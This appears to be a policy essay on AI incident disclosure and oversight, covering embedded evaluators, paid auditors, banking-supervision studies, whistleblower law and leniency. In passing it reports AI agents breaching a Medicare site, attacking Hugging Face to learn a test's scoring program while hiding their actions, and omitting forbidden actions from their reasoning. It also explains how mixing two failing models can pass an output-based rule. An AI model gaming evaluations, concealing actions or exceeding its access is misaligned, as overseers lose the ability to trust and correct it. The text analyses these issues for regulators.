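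The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. A prosecutor would have to show that the company built a model that did something harmful and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, but apparently not that anyone intended the harm. The idea suits cases like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI says the agent did something nobody wanted. It would not punish late reporting itself, but a developer that ignored its own records for two months might struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable steps.

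### Delay without proven deception

No authority has established that OpenAI or Anthropic deliberately deceived anyone about these incidents. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", which is a judgement about its speed and manner. The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The public therefore doesn't know whether the review reached a conclusion about OpenAI's honesty.

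The lack of a prosecution is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. Albanese said in September that the government would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In the United States, California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misrepresentation, but no court has ruled on it.

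The best argument that the companies did not deliberately conceal incidents is that they reported ones that might never have come out if they had said nothing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and the Philadelphia police were unlikely to search their spam for a tip written by an AI.

That argument has limits. After the Hugging Face attack, journalists and officials were looking for similar cases, and many employees had worked on the reviews. A company in that position might report small incidents because somebody was likely to leak them. The public evidence also consists largely of what the companies chose to report, so it can't show how they treat incidents they would rather keep quiet.

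*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, has the same problem. Of its 26 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may simply have published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

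The most useful missing evidence about OpenAI is what its employees wrote to one another between 12 August and 10 September. Those messages might show engineers honestly trying to work out what the agent had done, or managers discussing how long they could wait. The almost 100 pages that Australia released in November are its own officials' emails and texts, which show in detail how the government handled the news after it arrived.

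## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and protection for those who report

OpenAI's internal messages about the Medicare breach are on its own computers. Outsiders can get evidence like this by working inside the company, auditing it, or hearing from its employees. They can also give the company a reason to disclose such evidence voluntarily.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside the developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Government testers see what the developer sends them, while embedded evaluators could also look at the models staff are currently using, unreported test scores and the logs.

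METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is probably the best public example of what investigators can learn from internal records. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but METR could count the agents behind the attack and examine their messages and reasoning. It concluded that they had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. If that is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. Investigators also found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

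METR's count of the agents is more reliable than its conclusion about their aims, because models often leave forbidden actions out of their written reasoning. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the voluntary investigations of the attack produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. No regulator had required an outside investigation. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In a voluntary investigation, the company decides which records to hand over, and the investigator has to trust that they are complete.

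There is little public evidence of how the September pledges are working. The milestones the White House announced in December for six AI companies cover internal teams, auditors and board committees but not embedded evaluators. No embedded evaluator seems to have published any findings. The pledges will be much more useful if the evaluators can ask for any log, publish without the company's permission, and keep their access after an unwelcome report.

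Placing examiners inside a company isn't enough if nobody follows up on what they learn, as happened when the OCC received JPMorgan's reports of broken risk limits. Examiners also need both legal power and technical skill. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* describes how the two are separated in China, which has sent officials into its AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Some of the agencies with authority over the laboratories lack the technical capacity to judge those models, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to models or logs.

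### What happened when bank supervisors looked less closely

Banks offer better evidence on whether close supervision improves reporting, because some have had stricter supervisors than others. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Differences between the banks can't easily explain this, since both examined the same banks. *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) found that stricter supervisors were more likely to make banks correct their filings in ways that lowered reported income.

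*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) studied the opposite case, in which a supervisor began to monitor companies less closely. Until March 2006, the Federal Reserve collected detailed quarterly accounts from bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with more than $150 million of assets. It used the accounts to compare each company with similar ones and identify those in trouble. It then raised the threshold to $500 million. About 1,300 companies switched to a much shorter annual form, and the number in the two affected comparison groups fell from 1,425 to 172.

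Bisetti compared 108 listed companies just below the new threshold with 100 just above it, using data from 2004 to 2007. The Federal Reserve based the exemption on each company's assets as of June 2005 and announced the change months later, so companies couldn't shrink to qualify.

| What Bisetti measured | Change at companies with less supervision, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Share value relative to book equity | Fell by 7% |
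| Spending on consultants, auditors and other professionals | Rose by 25% |
| Money set aside for bad loans during the financial crisis | Lower than their circumstances justified, which raised reported profits |

Shareholders lost money when their bank was excused from some paperwork. Bisetti's explanation is that the Federal Reserve had been checking managers for free. Without those checks, shareholders had to pay for more of their own, mostly by hiring consultants on internal controls, and managers still had more freedom to act against shareholders' interests. The affected companies had spent about $130,000 a quarter on professional services, so a 25% rise costs roughly $130,000 a year. A company whose shares were worth $50 million would have lost $3.5 million in value, which is hard to explain by the fees alone.

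Some exempt companies kept filing the long form, and their shares lost a similar amount of value. This suggests the benefit came more from the Federal Reserve's attention to the accounts than from the accounts themselves.

The finding about bad loans is the most relevant to honest reporting but also the easiest to dispute. Companies below the threshold paid more to borrow during the crisis than those above it, so they had a stronger motive to overstate their profits as well as a better opportunity. Bisetti's study can't fully separate the effects of motive and opportunity. The companies were also small, and their businesses were simple compared with JPMorgan's credit derivatives or an AI developer's experiments.

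### Auditors whom the company pays

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors. In December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the administration on dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
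| Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models getting into computer systems unexpectedly | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditor may arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. The auditor's job is also narrow. According to Crowell & Moring's description of the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. A company could pass even if it had given AISI an old checkpoint or waited a month to report an incident, since neither is a failure of its monitoring.

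Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as is normal in finance, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Lehman had an auditor, and investors still learned nothing about Repo 105. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that might pollute heavily had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan arranged for auditors at a random half of the plants to be assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their plants polluted less.

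The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Checking an auditor's work on an AI developer would also be much harder than taking a second sample from a chimney. But a central fund would be cheap to set up for six companies.

The accord also leaves the auditor's findings largely inside the company. Delo points out that the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and that the accord doesn't require anyone to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for doing so. If an auditor told the board about a serious problem in February 2027, the government and the public could hear nothing without anyone breaking the accord.

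State law could make audits harder to avoid. Illinois has gone further than other states with SB 315, which requires safety audits as well as the more usual safety plans and incident reports. An audit requirement alone doesn't stop a company from looking for a more agreeable auditor. A new California law, AB 1405, addresses this by creating a public register of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence. Another, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety.

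In November a group of experts advising California's governor went further, recommending that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals would need legislation. The federal government is leaning instead toward self-regulation. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry create its own body to set safety standards, according to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Companies that write the standards, hire the auditors and receive the reports would control most of the oversight. Setting standards together may also cause them legal trouble, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

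### How two failing models can pass

A company can game some rules even when the auditor applies them honestly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rules have this weakness when a regulator sees only a system's answers.

Suppose a rule lets a service answer at most 30% of dangerous requests about hacking and at most 30% of those about biology. A developer has two models that both break the rule, and it sends each request to one of them at random.

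| Service | Hacking requests answered | Biology requests answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | Fails |
| Model B | 40% | 10% | Fails |
| Half of requests to each | 25% | 25% | Passes |

The developer hasn't improved either model. A user who wants help with biology can repeat the question and has an 87.5% chance of reaching model A at least once in three attempts.

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues concerns a regulator who works through incentives. Developers pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence whose value depends on their test results. Ideally, every developer that meets the rule expects to profit and every developer that breaks it expects to lose money. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve this only if every mixture of failing systems also fails. (The proof also needs a technical condition about systems exactly on the borderline.)

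Suppose the fee is $10 million and the best licence for the half-and-half service is worth $11 million on average. That is the average of what the licence would be worth to a service using only model A and to one using only model B, so it must be worth at least $11 million to at least one of them. That service would also enter the market, although it breaks the rule. If the regulator makes the licence less generous to keep both single-model services out, the half-and-half service stays out too, even though it meets the rule as written.

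Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that mixed three forbidden patterns of results in equal parts. The regulator gave the provider a valuable licence when it compared the provider's results with each forbidden pattern separately, but not when it also treated every mixture of the three as forbidden.

If the regulator forbids mixtures, a single, honestly built model that answers 25% of requests in each field would also lose its licence, because its results look the same as the mixture's. The regulator could instead limit the average across the two fields to 20%. Both models and the mixture average 25%, so all three would fail. But a model that answered no hacking requests and 38% of biology requests would pass with an average of 19%, despite the danger in biology.

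Many safety frameworks and regulations require a system to pass every item on a checklist, and such rules usually have this weakness. The theorem assumes that developers know their own results and care only about profit, and it applies when the regulator judges by outputs alone. An evaluator inside the company could see that there were two models and test each one, so this access can solve a problem that no scoring rule can.

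### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before an auditor arrives. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

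These protections have gaps. An engineer outside the safety staff who notices something alarming in a log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of lawbreaking, so it may not help if the company has done nothing illegal. For example, OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia doesn't seem to have broken any reporting rule.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No other group exposed more than employees did.

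Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a large customer and a whistleblower can receive a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could include only frauds that somebody had discovered, so nobody knows how many employees kept quiet.

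SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. The SEC does, typically paying 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million for information about securities violations. This could soon matter more for AI. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An employee who showed that a developer had misled investors about a serious safety problem might qualify for a reward, but one who showed that it had misled only AISI probably would not.

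A secret should be harder to keep when more people know it, but people in the same company don't decide independently whether to report it. If they did, and each had a 5% chance of telling a regulator, a secret shared by three people would get out 14% of the time, and one shared by forty would get out 87% of the time. More than a hundred people attended the Cruise meeting that discussed the dragging, and none is known to have called a regulator to explain it. Many probably assumed that the people whose job it was would do so.

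A whistleblower also sees only part of what is happening. An engineer who reports an alarming log may not know that a colleague has already fixed the cause, so a regulator still needs the power to ask the company for the rest of the information.

### Leniency for companies that confess

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents, so the American government relies on them to do so voluntarily. In October, when the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports, the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But on 12 November the Force reportedly advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, perhaps longer.

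Press accounts disagree about who would benefit from the proposed liability relief. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) likewise described relief for developers whose models carry out attacks. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for the victims, companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

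The second reading looks better supported. Geller quotes the Force's concern for organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits a hacked bank much better than a developer whose agent did the hacking. The administration's statement, as reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, also treats the two groups separately, mentioning reporting standards for developers and protection from legal consequences for banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure. Under either reading, the advice is not binding, because the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

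Leniency for developers could still be a good idea, because heavy penalties can discourage them from looking for incidents. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer's agents have caused an incident it doesn't know about. Searching the logs would cost $1 million and certainly find any such incident. If there is an incident and the developer doesn't search, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it, and the unrepaired fault will cost the developer another $10 million later. For now, assume that the developer reports whatever it finds.

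| Penalty if outsiders discover the incident | Penalty if the developer reports it | Expected cost of not searching | Expected cost of searching | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $4.4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $50 million | $8 million | $21 million | No |
| $50 million | $5 million | $8 million | $3 million | Yes |

In the second row, the tenfold increase in the penalty makes it cheaper for the developer to accept a small chance of being caught than to pay for a search that might make a $50 million fine certain. Leniency in the third row restores the developer's reason to search.

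A less honest developer could search, fix the fault and say nothing. Outsiders discover one incident in five, so silence costs it a fifth of the full penalty on average. In the first row, silence costs $1 million and reporting costs $5 million, so the developer would keep quiet. In the third row, silence costs $10 million, so it would report. The developer has a reason to be honest only if reporting cuts the penalty by more than 80%.

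A general 12-month limit on liability would therefore be the wrong design. If it cut the penalty to $5 million whether or not the developer had come forward, the company would be back in the first row, willing to search but not to report what it finds. The discount has to depend on a prompt and complete report, and the full penalty must stay heavy.

Leniency can also make a company less careful about preventing incidents, because each one brings a smaller penalty. The regulator still has to trust that the company has reported everything. A developer could report five harmless incidents to earn a reputation for candour and leave out a serious one.

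There is little evidence that AI developers need leniency to report incidents. Hoefer notes that Anthropic reported its model's 20 visa applications to the government without any promise of lighter treatment. But according to CNA, AI companies disclosed some of the year's incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

Competition authorities have long fought cartels with leniency policies that let the first company to confess escape punishment. These policies work partly because each member fears that another will confess first. When a developer's own logs hold the only evidence of an incident, it has no rival that could report first, but its employees could. If they have good protection, and perhaps a reward, the company has to consider that one of them may report the incident before it does.
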